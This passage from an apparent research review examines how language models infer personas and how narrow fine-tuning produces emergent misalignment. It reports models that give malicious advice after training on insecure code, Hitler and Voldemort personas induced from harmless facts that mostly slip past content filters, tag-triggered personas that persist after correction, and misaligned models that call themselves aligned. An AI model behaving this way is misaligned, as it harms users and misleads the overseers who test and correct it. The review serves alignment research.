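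*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026) used SAEs to compare three situations in Gemma-3-4B, a chat model with 34 layers. The model replied to emotional messages as the Assistant, replied as one of four characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog named Poppy), or wrote a story on request. The analysis covered layers 9, 17 and 22 and kept only features that were common enough, distinguished between the situations and had a consistent effect when steered, which left 108, 225 and 196 features respectively.

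They found 15 features that made other speakers more like the Assistant. Some produced its habits, such as comforting the user or offering more help, while others made a character describe itself as an AI. On average, the habit features were active in 82% of the Assistant's replies and 57% of the roleplay replies. In stories, both groups were active at most 2.2% of the time, with one exception in layer 9. The feature for comforting the user was active in at least 99.5% of replies by every roleplay character, including the robot.

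The characters became more distinct in deeper layers. All four characters and the Assistant shared 24 features in layer 9 but only 9 in layer 22. In layer 9, most features concerned what kind of text to write. Features for style became common in layer 17, and those for subjects such as teaching or machinery were most common in layer 22. A probe at only one layer would miss this change.

Danilov and colleagues also found features that separate playing a character from talking about playing one. They call the state of playing a character Immersive Simulation Mode. One of its features was active in 4.3% of the Assistant's replies, in all of the stories, and in 45% to 100% of the replies by each roleplay character. Suppressing this feature made the model comment on how it would portray the character instead of speaking as the character. The feature sometimes became active when a user of the plain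 Assistant expressed strong emotion, most often stress, and some of the Assistant's replies in these cases took on a theatrical tone. Danilov and colleagues think this is related to drift along the Assistant Axis, a direction that runs between the Assistant and other personas.

The main risk with this method is reading too much into the features. A language model described each feature's effect. It agreed with a human annotator on 92% of sampled outputs, but the researchers had to choose the categories. Random directions also changed the model's behaviour consistently in 40 to 72% of cases, depending on the layer. But none of them brought out the Assistant, and the main results also held in Llama-3.1-8B with a different set of SAEs. The broad contrast between roleplay and stories is therefore more reliable than the exact number of features.

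### Are the speakers nested?

These results could mean that the speakers are nested, with the Assistant as an author who gives a voice to the janitor. Or the janitor could be a separate speaker who shares some of the Assistant's habits. Danilov and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

A kind janitor would also comfort a user, so that behavior alone doesn't establish nesting. The features for being an AI are better evidence, because we wouldn't expect them to be active if the model were simulating only a human janitor. One of them was active in 47% to 99% of replies, depending on the character. Steering could also bring the Assistant back after a character had started talking. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) is also consistent with nesting, since it finds that prompting a model to play a persona changes its internal representation of truth very little.

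The stories are harder to reconcile with nesting. A user asked the Assistant to write them, so if the network always represented the author behind a character, we would expect it to represent the Assistant there. It may instead represent a novelist as the author. A simpler explanation is that many of these features depend on the listener. The roleplay characters were replying to a user who expressed an emotion, while the people in the stories were not talking to a user. Danilov and colleagues used different characters in the two situations, so their comparison cannot separate the effect of the character from that of the listener. Researchers could test this by putting the same English teacher in a roleplay and in a story, with the same pupil saying the same things to her in both.

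Partial pooling is a third possible explanation. "You are Jane, an English teacher" gives the network little information about Jane, so it might fill in the rest from the Assistant. In that case, the Assistant's features should fade as the context includes more of Jane's own words, but if the Assistant is an author speaking through Jane, they should remain. Danilov and colleagues gave each character a one-line description and recorded replies of only 50 tokens, so their main experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Repeating it with one, ten and a hundred pages of Jane's dialogue could distinguish them.

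## Predicting how a speaker inferred in one context carries over to another

Suppose a model has read ten pages of Jane teaching English and now has to predict whether she would hand in a lost wallet. Although the lessons never mention wallets, the model can do better than guessing what the average person would do if people who talk like Jane tend to be more or less honest than average.

### Traits that go together

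In the earlier example of the gardeners, no document linked Latin plant names to lost wallets. Now suppose that some people wrote about both, and that 70% of those who used Latin names would hand in a wallet, compared with 30% of the others. If half of all gardeners use Latin names, seeing a gardener use one raises the predicted probability that they would hand in a wallet from 0.5 to 0.7. The two traits co-vary across people, so evidence about one is evidence about the other, even though plant names have nothing to do with honesty. Marks and colleagues expect training on one subject to change a chat model's behaviour on others for the same reason, which is that a person who does the first thing is more likely to do the second.

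For traits on a scale, the partial pooling formula needs one more factor. Let traits A and B follow a joint normal distribution across speakers with correlation ρ, and measure both in standard deviations from the population mean. If we have observed only A, and the speaker's sentences average ȳ, the best estimate of B is

ρ · w · ȳ,

where w is the same weight as before. Take a speaker who averages 3 on trait A, with w = 1/3 and ρ = 0.5. The estimate is 1 for A and 0.5 for B. If the average stays at 3 as the text grows, w approaches 1 and the estimates approach 3 and 1.5. But the share of the variance in B that remains unexplained is 1 − ρ²w, which never falls below 0.75 here. More text makes up for a small sample, but not for a weak correlation.

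Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, tested whether a network needs this co-variation in its training data. They suggest that sources such as news organisations and government agencies fall into groups whose members are similar in style and reliability. They call such a group a persona, which is one level above the individual speaker. No source is right about everything, but a model that has learned the group can predict that a source reliable on vaccines will also be reliable on the economy.

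They trained small Transformers on arithmetic equations, each labelled with the agent that wrote it. Every operator has a true and a false meaning, such as addition and subtraction. Three agents used all four operators, and four others used only three. In one version of the data, two of the first three agents usually gave true answers on every operator and the third usually gave false ones. In the other, each of the three was truthful on only two operators, with little overlap between agents.

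Joshi and colleagues then tested the other four agents on the operator those agents had never used. In the first version, the network predicted true answers for the agent that had been truthful so far and false answers for the one that had been untruthful. In the second version, the predictions showed no clear pattern, and the network tended to predict false answers even for the most truthful agent. Among the three agents with complete records, the one most like this agent was untruthful on the missing operator. The network was still generalising from similar agents, but being truthful on three operators no longer meant being truthful on the fourth.

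Linear probes recovered both the true and the false answer from the activations, whichever agent the equation named. The network seems to compute both and then choose one according to the speaker. If larger models work the same way, a change of speaker would require only a different choice among answers already available to the network, without any new knowledge. However, the labels make this task much easier than predicting ordinary text, where a model has to work out the source.

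The evidence from a real chat model is more mixed. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca, an early open chat model, on true answers to questions that often attract false ones. On unrelated questions from the same benchmark, human judges rated 58% of its answers truthful, up from 32%. On a separate set of common misconceptions, the share rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Part of the larger gain may come from learning to say "no", since many of the benchmark's questions rest on a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer. Training on false answers carried over more clearly, lowering the share of truthful answers on the misconceptions from 54% to 31%.

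### A known person or a set of quirks

When several answers in a context all fit one famous person, the broad explanation is that this person is speaking, and the narrow one is that each answer is a separate quirk of an otherwise ordinary speaker. Only the broad explanation affects which answers to expect on other subjects.

The broad explanation has low prior odds because a chat model rarely speaks as any particular historical figure. Suppose these odds are 1 to 100,000. The person would give each answer with probability 0.90, whereas an ordinary speaker with an arbitrary quirk would give it with probability 0.05, since many other answers are possible. Each fact multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.05, or 18. The last column of the table shows the predicted probability of an opinion on an unrelated subject that the person would express 90% of the time and an ordinary speaker 1% of the time.

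| Facts in the context | Odds on the known person | Probability of the known person | Probability of the unrelated opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 100,000 | 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1 to 309 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 1 to 17 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 1.05 to 1 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 19 to 1 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 340 to 1 | 0.997 | 0.90 |

The odds start to favor the broad explanation at the fourth fact, because 18⁴ is 104,976. Measured in bits, the broad explanation starts 16.6 behind the narrow one and gains 4.2 with each fact. A broad explanation can become the more probable one despite a tiny prior because it accounts for all the answers together. Statisticians call this preference for an explanation that covers more facts with fewer assumptions a Bayesian Occam's razor.

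These numbers are invented, and the assumption that every fact is equally strong evidence is generous. Facts about one life overlap, so once we know where and when someone was born, their schooling and military service are less surprising. This overlap would delay the crossing, as would competition from other broad explanations. For example, "an Austrian born in the 1880s" has a far higher prior than any one Austrian and predicts many of the same facts.

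### Harmless facts about Hitler

In the post *In-Context Learning Alone Can Induce Weird Generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment with facts about Adolf Hitler. Each fact is a question with a first-person answer, such as that the speaker was born in Austria near the German border. Other answers cover topics like favourite music and daily habits. No answer names Hitler or expresses a political or moral view.

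After a varying number of facts, the researchers asked one of ten questions. Five were about the speaker's identity, such as their name and their mother's name. The other five were about things unrelated to the facts, such as what the speaker would do as ruler of the world. The researchers asked each question in a separate conversation and repeated this 20 times, so each point on their curves is based on 100 answers to the identity questions and 100 to the unrelated ones. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, rating those to the unrelated questions from 0 to 100 for alignment.

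Llama 3.3 70B identified as Hitler in half of its answers after about six facts, and in nearly all of them by 15. The belief-dynamics formula fits this curve well. If the prior odds were 1 to 100,000, reaching half at six facts would mean that each fact multiplied the odds by about 7. But we can't infer the prior and the strength of the evidence separately from this halfway point, because a less likely persona with stronger evidence per fact could reach it after the same number of facts.

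The alignment score fell over the same range of facts. The post's summary gives a drop from about 92 to 53, while its main text gives 20 to 30 at 32 facts, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but it is large either way. On a broader set of 38 questions, the average fell only from about 91 to 74, and scores on questions about AI and society hardly changed. We would expect this if the model is drawing on what people wrote about Hitler, because his biography has little to do with AI.

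GPT-4.1 took on the identity about as readily, levelling off near 90%, but its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80. Qwen3-Next 80B needed more facts than Llama to take on the identity, and GPT-OSS 120B was the most resistant. Berczi and colleagues also tried other material.

| Examples in the context | What happened |
|---|---|
| The film character Terminator, set in 1984, when he is a killer | About 30% evil answers from Llama with 32 examples; 44% from GPT-4.1 after one example, then 70 to 79% |
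| The same character, set in 1995, when he is a protector | 2 to 8% evil answers from either model |
| US presidents (Lincoln, Roosevelt, Washington) | 40 to 60% of answers related to the president with 32 examples |
| Names of German cities, Israeli dishes or birds | Almost no change with up to 90 examples |

GPT-4.1 adopted the Hitler persona less readily than Llama did but adopted the Terminator persona much faster. The prior therefore depends on both the persona and the model, so it makes little sense to call a model generally suggestible.

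Berczi and colleagues explain the failures in the last row by saying that cities, dishes and birds don't point to a coherent persona that the model already knows. A second reason may be that a single narrow rule, such as "use the names in an old bird book", predicts every answer in the bird set about as well as a nineteenth-century speaker would. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so no number of examples will bring the odds of a nineteenth-century speaker up to even. However, fine-tuning on archaic bird names does make models answer as if they lived in the nineteenth century, so neither explanation can be complete.

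In a later paper, Kim, Berczi and Ududec extended the work to nine personas and thirteen models. Identity adoption passed 50% within 3 to 10 facts. They also added a comparison missing from the first study, between harmless and harmful figures. Models that fully adopted harmless figures showed almost no misalignment, while those given harmful figures expressed those figures' views on unrelated questions at rates of up to 80%. The drop in alignment scores therefore depends on who the facts describe, and isn't just the result of a long run of biography disrupting a chat model's training.

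The facts are hard to screen for because a filter that examines each one separately will find nothing wrong with it. Content filters flagged 3% of the biographical contexts, compared with 24 to 33% of direct instructions to take on the same persona.

### Famous, obscure and ordinary people

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* used the same procedure on Llama 3.3 70B with 15 personas, and the average results were much weaker. Ten of the personas were historical figures, such as Charles Darwin and Ada Lovelace, and five were character types, such as an Athenian chronicler.

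| Facts in the context | 4 | 6 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average identity adoption | 0.3% | 10% | 25% | 47% | 50% |

With 32 facts, the more famous figures reached 80 to 100% and the more obscure ones stayed at 0%, so the gradual average hides very different outcomes. The obscure figures may have stayed at 0% because the model gives them a much lower prior, or because it knows too little about them for the facts to favour them over anyone else from the period. More facts would eventually overcome a low prior, but they wouldn't help if the model has never learned who the person was.

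The study also tested whether the facts have to be about the right person. Linear truth probes scored false statements that the figure would have believed and false statements on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. In Llama, 32 facts about the figure widened the gap between the two by 0.88 on the probe's scale. Facts mixed at random from the other 14 biographies widened it by 0.67, and encyclopedia-style facts by 0.33. Much of the shift in Llama seems to come from inferring some kind of historical speaker. In the smaller Qwen 3 8B, only facts about the right figure had a positive effect.

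Ordinary people are even harder to predict. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) used Psych-201, a large collection of data from psychology experiments. The researchers placed an interview before each participant's record, giving the person's age, gender, nationality, education and, where available, diagnoses and questionnaire results. This barely improved predictions of what that person did in the experiment, in either base or chat models.

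The formula for two traits may explain why. Facts about Darwin identify one person, whose opinions are recorded in many books, so ρ is close to 1 for anything he wrote about. A participant's age and education only narrow down the population, and if they correlate at 0.2 with some choice in an experiment, knowing them exactly would explain 4% of the variation in that choice. The life stories in Kang's simulated surveys had a similar limit.

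### Evidence that stays behind a tag

Pooling is again the question when deciding how much evidence about a speaker in one context should count in another. Berczi and colleagues tested this by putting a marker at the beginning and end of some examples.

In the first experiment, the context contained equal numbers of facts about Hitler and answers from an ordinary AI, such as that it has no birthplace. Only the facts about Hitler had tags. When a new question also had tags, the model answered as Hitler nearly every time. Without them, its answers stayed closer to the Assistant's. Moving the tags to the AI's answers reversed the result, so the model had learned from the context alone that the two kinds of text had different speakers.

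They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 so that the persona would appear only when a question had tags. The model identified as Hitler 60% of the time on tagged questions. Finally, they tried to undo this by putting an ordinary AI's answers into the context, with or without tags.

The table compares the results with what different amounts of pooling predict. It assumes that tagged counter-evidence lowers the natural log odds of the persona by 5, and that with partial pooling, untagged counter-evidence has one fifth of that effect.

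| Pooling between tagged and untagged text | Persona after tagged counter-evidence | Persona after untagged counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 60% |
| Partial | 1% | 36% |
| Full | 1% | 1% |
| Observed | 0% | 72% |

The results are closest to what no pooling predicts. None of the three predicts a rise, but the rise may be due to chance. If each percentage is based on 100 answers, as in the main experiment, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a 1-point fall to a 25-point rise. The real uncertainty is larger because the answers come from only five questions. Even so, a fall to 36% would be hard to reconcile with the data.

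Berczi and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign that the model keeps separate posteriors for tagged and untagged text, so that evidence for the Assistant in one strengthens the persona in the other by contrast. But if the posteriors were fully separate, evidence from untagged text would not change the posterior for tagged text. Berczi and colleagues suggest a better explanation for a similar rise in another experiment, where a few of the AI's answers at first made a fine-tuned persona more likely. The question-and-answer format resembled the fine-tuning data, and the model may have responded to the format before the content outweighed it.

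A hierarchical model that estimated the variation between contexts from the same training data would also pool very little here, because the tag always separated two speakers in those data. Ordinary conversations rarely have such a reliable marker, so the result doesn't tell us how much models pool between, say, a work email and a chat with a friend. It does show that testing the model without the tag may reveal nothing about its behaviour with the tag, and that trying to correct the model without the tag may not change that behaviour.

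Counter-evidence also worked less well after longer fine-tuning. Berczi and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the facts without tags, so the persona appeared everywhere. After two passes through the data, the model identified as Hitler 71% of the time, and putting an ordinary AI's answers in the context recovered 68% of the lost alignment. After five passes, the model identified as Hitler 99% of the time, and the same kind of context recovered only 14%.

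They describe the later persona as having crystallised, but alignment may recover less because that persona starts out more probable. Suppose the context lowers the persona's log odds by the same amount in both cases, and alignment recovers in proportion to the fall in the persona's probability. If the persona starts at a probability of 71%, a 68% recovery requires lowering its log odds by about 2.1. The same reduction would take a persona from 99% to 92%, a recovery of 7%. From 97%, which is within sampling error of 99%, the recovery would be 18%. The observed recovery of 14% lies between 7% and 18%, so it doesn't require the persona to have become more rigid.

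### Is the model only playing a part?

A reader who tried to reproduce the first result put 15 of the questions and answers into a single user message, and Llama 3.3 70B sometimes replied by discussing the person they seemed to describe. The reader objected that the model seemed to have recognised a request to play a part rather than inferred who was speaking. Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen the same behaviour and agreed that personas induced by context are largely role-play. They argued that this is still persona inference, because the model has to work out whom the examples describe and then answers new questions as that person would.

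Both sides seem right about different levels. A speaker who is Hitler and an Assistant playing Hitler would give the same biographical answers, so more biographical facts can't distinguish them, just as gardening couldn't distinguish Vera from Max. A request to step out of character might reveal which one is speaking.

*Personascope* (Berczi, Kim et al., 2026) puts questions like this to several models and combines the answers into two scores from 0 to 1. Adoption depth measures how fully a model speaks as the persona and whether it continues when asked to stop. Value drift measures how far the persona makes it give harmful advice or express harmful attitudes. The table shows GPT-4.1 as Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books.

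| How the researchers induced the persona | Adoption depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 facts in the context | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning on facts, with a tag that activates the persona | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning on facts, without a tag | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| A prompt with only the words "You are Lord Voldemort." | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| A prompt that also tells the model to speak and answer in character | 0.99 | 0.64 |

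The model would call itself Voldemort in every case, but with 32 facts in the context it refused to say how a leader could silence critical journalists, while the fine-tuned and fully instructed versions gave advice. Both prompts name the speaker outright, yet adding the instruction to answer in character more than tripled the value drift. This suggests that values don't follow automatically from the speaker's identity, since the name alone would then have produced nearly as much drift. The model also seems to consider what the user wants the character for.

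No combination of model, persona and method produced a large change in values without some change in identity. This is consistent with a shared latent variable that links the two, with the Assistant's own values limiting how much of its effect reaches the output. Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly changed when given facts in the context, and even the full prompt produced an adoption depth of only 0.35, compared with 0.96 for Llama. It rarely refused to answer questions about its identity, so it was mostly answering as the Assistant.

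These scores are rough because most configurations had only eight samples per question and the wording of the questions strongly affected the results. Voldemort's rate of making in-character excuses for knowing about modern things fell from 0.94 to 0.55 when the researchers replaced leading questions with open ones. The reported figures come from the open versions.

False beliefs carry over less than opinions do. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on 300 answers by each historical figure, had it state a false claim that the figure would have believed, and then told it that many experts disagreed. The model stood by the false claim only 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true claims that the figure believed. It often withdrew the false claim while still speaking as the figure.

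### Yes-or-no answers to nonsense questions

A context full of biographical facts about Hitler contains words that occur near his opinions in the training text, so some of the effect could come from associations between words rather than from an inferred speaker. Radmard (2025), in *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, tried to remove those associations by using questions with no sensible answer, such as "Would teaspoons whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami?"

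The experiment has two stages. In the first, a prompt tells a model to give either good or dangerous advice in one area, such as medicine, finance or sport. The model answers a question in that area, and Radmard then measures how likely it is to answer "yes" or "no" to each nonsense question. These probabilities differ between the good and the dangerous persona. In the second stage, a new conversation contains only the nonsense questions that best separate the two personas, each with the answer that one persona was more likely to give than the other. The questions and their order are the same for both personas, so only the answers differ.

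Radmard then asked for advice again and compared the probabilities the model gave to prewritten good and dangerous answers. In Mistral Small 24B, yes-or-no answers from the dangerous persona made dangerous advice more probable than random answers did. The effect spread to other areas of advice, and was largest for sport whichever area the answers came from. So the answers seem to convey a general disposition more strongly than a subject.

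A single such answer is very weak evidence. If one persona would say "yes" 60% of the time and the other 50%, a "yes" multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 1.2. About 16 of these answers would equal one of the biographical facts in the worked example. Radmard made the signal as strong as possible by choosing the most informative questions and always using the answer that favoured the intended persona. The experiment also used a sensitive measure of success, a shift in probabilities rather than a change in what the model wrote. It therefore shows that a model can pick up a speaker's disposition from answers that each carry very little information, but not that this would often happen in ordinary use.

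Feng and Radmard argue in a second post that, because the questions match, the effect must come from contextual inference and the model's tendency to stay consistent, not from links formed in training between particular words and traits. Matching the questions rules out their content as an explanation, but it doesn't show that the model infers a persona in any rich sense. A single dimension running from cooperative to contrary might be enough to produce the same answers.

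Two further results are hard to explain with a simple account. In Llama 3.1 8B, only the answers collected after medical advice reliably affected every area, and financial advice was hardly affected by any answers. In Mistral, Radmard also collected yes-or-no answers after removing the prompt that had asked for dangerous advice, while leaving the advice itself in the conversation. Those answers had the opposite effect, making later advice safer. Radmard suggests that unexplained dangerous advice in the model's own past replies led it to adopt a defensive persona, which the yes-or-no answers then passed on. That is possible, but the simpler prediction was that a speaker who has just given dangerous advice for no reason would give more of it. A shared latent explains why evidence on one subject should change behaviour on another, but predicting the direction of the change also requires knowing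 which speaker the model has inferred.

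## Predicting how fine-tuning on narrow data changes the default speaker

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so a speaker introduced by fine-tuning can appear in every later conversation without any examples in the context. If the Assistant's replies in the training data contain hidden security flaws, the model might learn only to write flawed code. Or it might come to treat the Assistant as someone who would write such code on purpose, which would also change its answers about medicine, money and power.

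### How training resembles updating

Marks and colleagues' idea that post-training works like evidence about the Assistant is a hypothesis, not a result, but a toy model shows why it is plausible. Suppose a chat model really were a mixture of possible Assistants, with weight wₛ on speaker s, and that fine-tuning could change only these weights. Let each weight be proportional to exp(aₛ), where aₛ is an adjustable score. For a training reply x, the gradient of the log-likelihood is

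∂/∂aₛ log Σᵣ wᵣ p(x | r) = p(s | x) − wₛ.

Each training step therefore raises the score of any speaker whose posterior probability, given the reply, is higher than its current weight. In the forum post, the physicist's weight was 0.20 and the posterior after "evacuate" was 0.80, so training on that word would raise the physicist's score, just as Bayes' rule raises the physicist's probability.

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the same likelihood ratio however certain the model already is, but the gradient shrinks as the weight on one speaker approaches 1. Suppose an insecure reply is L times as likely from a malicious Assistant as from an honest one, and a secure reply is L times as likely from the honest one. Once nearly all the weight is on the malicious Assistant, a secure reply moves the scores about L times as far as another insecure reply would. Undoing the training in the toy model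 takes about 1/L as many secure replies as there were insecure ones, whereas Bayes' rule would require equal numbers.

A real network has no list of probabilities for the different speakers that training could adjust. Training might instead change what each speaker would say, give one of them a new habit, or blur the differences between them.

### Insecure code, wrong advice and old bird names

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a vulnerability. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment on four models and trained a control version of each on secure code. The table shows the alignment scores, from 0 to 100, that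 a GPT-4o judge gave the models' answers to eight open-ended questions.

| Model | Before | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Training on secure code did not lower the scores of the two GPT models, so the flaws in the insecure code must have caused their decline. The Qwen results are harder to interpret because training on secure code lowered those scores too. Qwen3's coherence score fell from 98.8 to about 50 after training on either secure or insecure code.

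In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o also became broadly misaligned when trained on wrong answers in any of eight subjects other than code, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on correct answers in the same subjects did not have this effect. In an example from OpenAI, the model trained on wrong car advice was asked for ten ways to make money quickly and listed robbing a bank first. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so training on wrong answers must do more than remove that safety training.

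Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written reply, so they suggest that the training draws on a representation already in the model. A new speaker, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy" persona, sometimes appeared in the model's written reasoning. This fits the idea that training shifts probability toward speakers who would have given the rewarded answers.

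The new speaker need not be malicious. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* recounts that Betley and colleagues also found that training on archaic bird names produces a nineteenth-century persona. People of that time would have used those names, so a shift of weight toward such speakers explains the result. But if the examples are equally informative either way, Bayes' rule alone doesn't explain why training on them works so much better than putting them in the context. Training may reach a broad change more easily than a narrow one, as earlier work cited by Costa and Vicente suggests for misalignment.

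### Villains and satirists

To see what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They measured each feature's activity on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, then steered the model with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. Of the ten that controlled misalignment best, the strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. The change in its activity also distinguished every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

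Many of the other nine features concerned sarcasm, which helps explain why training on obviously wrong advice had different effects from training on subtly wrong advice. Models trained on obviously wrong answers, such as telling someone never to see a doctor, gave more absurd or satirical replies and had a more active feature for sarcasm in fiction. Models trained on subtly wrong answers had a more active feature for understatement. A satirist is a likely author of obviously wrong advice, while someone who wants to mislead would make the errors harder to notice. These differences are some of the best evidence for the reweighting account, though no single feature matched the full pattern of any model's behaviour.

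The share of wrong answers mattered too. With 6,000 training examples, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. This would make sense if speakers have different error rates, since someone who leaves a flaw in one program out of ten is more likely to be careless than malicious. At 5% wrong answers, the toxic persona feature was already more active, although behavioural tests still showed no misalignment. A small shift of weight toward malicious speakers could explain this, because their answers would still be too rare for the tests to detect.

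Wang and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 insecure programs, then reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1% by retraining it on about 120 secure ones. Exact Bayesian updating would need thousands of secure programs, unless each were much stronger evidence than an insecure one. The toy model gives the right number if L is 50, but that value is chosen to fit. Retraining on correct health advice worked nearly as well, reducing misaligned answers to 0.5%, although the model still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure programs. The health advice thus seems to have changed something shared between subjects while leaving part of the coding habit in place.

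In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) investigated where such features come from. They found similar features in four open models and searched a million web documents for text that activated them. The matches included many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on AI-written questions and answers based on the same content did.

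A hierarchical model offers a simple explanation by treating a harmful reply from the Assistant as evidence about the Assistant and a story about a villain as evidence about the villain. Vetter and colleagues point out that the cause could be either the structure of the replies or their AI-written phrasing. Training on harmful replies written by people would help separate these possible causes.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) finds that some harmful examples cause more misalignment than others, and that the most influential examples differ between models. We would expect this variation between models if they start with different prior probabilities for the possible speakers, or different predictions about what each speaker would say.

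### How far a behaviour spreads

If a single disposition underlies bad advice in every subject, the rate in one subject should predict the rate in another. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe advice in one area and measured how often they gave it in others. They used many different training settings, and found that the two rates approximately follow

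Φ⁻¹(p_new) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p_trained),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on a standard normal curve. For training on medical advice and testing on home repairs, one line accounted for 97% of the variance across models and settings.

A shared latent variable would produce this line. Suppose training raises a disposition u, and a reply in subject d is unsafe when k_d·u plus standard normal noise exceeds a threshold t_d. The probability p_d of an unsafe reply then satisfies Φ⁻¹(p_d) = k_d·u − t_d. Eliminating u from the equations for the two subjects gives a straight line whose slope β is the ratio of their k values.

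One such variable can't explain all the results, because the slope depended on which layers the researchers trained. The slope between medical advice and home repairs was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. If the intercept were −0.6 in both cases, a number invented for illustration, a 95% rate of unsafe medical advice would imply unsafe repair advice 67% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained models to flatter users, the two slopes were nearly the same and the behaviour spread almost completely.

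When each model's results were predicted from a line fitted to the other models, the median share of variance explained was 0.94 for flattery but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. The lines therefore summarise known models better than they forecast how unsafe a new one will be.

The prompt used during training also affects how far a behaviour spreads. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a default persona is shared across contexts and that local personas build on it. In one example, training without a system prompt made Qwen3-4B accept every harmful request. Explicitly instructing the trained model to refuse such requests lowered acceptance only to 26%, whereas the original model accepted none.

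This resembles partial pooling. Suppose a context's behaviour is the sum of a shared part with variance Vₘ and a local part with variance V_c. When training shifts the behaviour in that context, the expected fraction of the shift that belongs to the shared part is

Vₘ / (Vₘ + V_c).

If Vₘ is 1, the fraction is 80% for a context with V_c = 0.25 and 20% for one with V_c = 4. The effects of training should therefore spread further when the training context closely follows the default.

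Zhao and colleagues tested whether a system prompt's effect on a model's activations predicts how strongly a behaviour trained under that prompt stays confined to it. They trained 120 models on four behaviours, each under 15 different system prompts. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the activations from the default. This distance had an average correlation with confinement of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B.

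A further experiment changed a context's distance from the default directly. The model was first trained to give its default responses to ordinary web text in a "playful" context, then taught a new behaviour in that context. For flattery, the gap between the behaviour's rate under the training prompt and its average rate elsewhere fell from 26.0 to 5.6 points. For mentioning goblins, the gap fell only from 61.9 to 51.3 points, so distance from the default can't be the only factor.

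OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to a reward for its "Nerdy" personality. The reward tended to favour replies with creature words. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent in its responses as elsewhere. The remaining third appeared in conversations that didn't use the personality.

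### Is it a persona or just similar prompts?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that talk of an evil persona is misleading. For each of 822 prompts from real conversations, they measured the distance between the original model's activations and its average activations on the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to that data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. These figures come from the layer with the best correlation and from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so they overstate how well distance predicts the harmfulness of a single answer.

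Format also had a large effect. When the researchers rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing its content, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. They also compared fine-tuning with a system prompt that told the original model to be evil and with eight evil examples in the context. The correlation with distance averaged −0.75 for fine-tuning, −0.08 for the evil prompt and +0.43 for the examples, but for the evil prompt it ranged from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another.

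These results count against a complete switch to an evil speaker, but they are compatible with a shift of weight that depends on context, because training data also contain evidence about when a speaker appears. An evil system prompt applies to the whole conversation, whereas insecure code doesn't show whether the malicious speaker also answers questions about poetry. Li and colleagues give stronger evidence against a single misaligned persona. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the activation direction for misalignment from medical advice was almost unrelated to the one from insecure code. Removing the code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing the medical direction lowered it to 1.3%.

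### Harmful models that call themselves aligned

If narrow fine-tuning gives a model a single malicious persona, the model should also describe itself as misaligned. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 32B separately on six training sets. They asked each model whether it more closely resembled a description of an aligned AI or a misaligned one. They also showed each model one of its own answers beside an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give.

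| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Harmful answers, taking the worst of ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Risky finance, extreme sports, bad medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |
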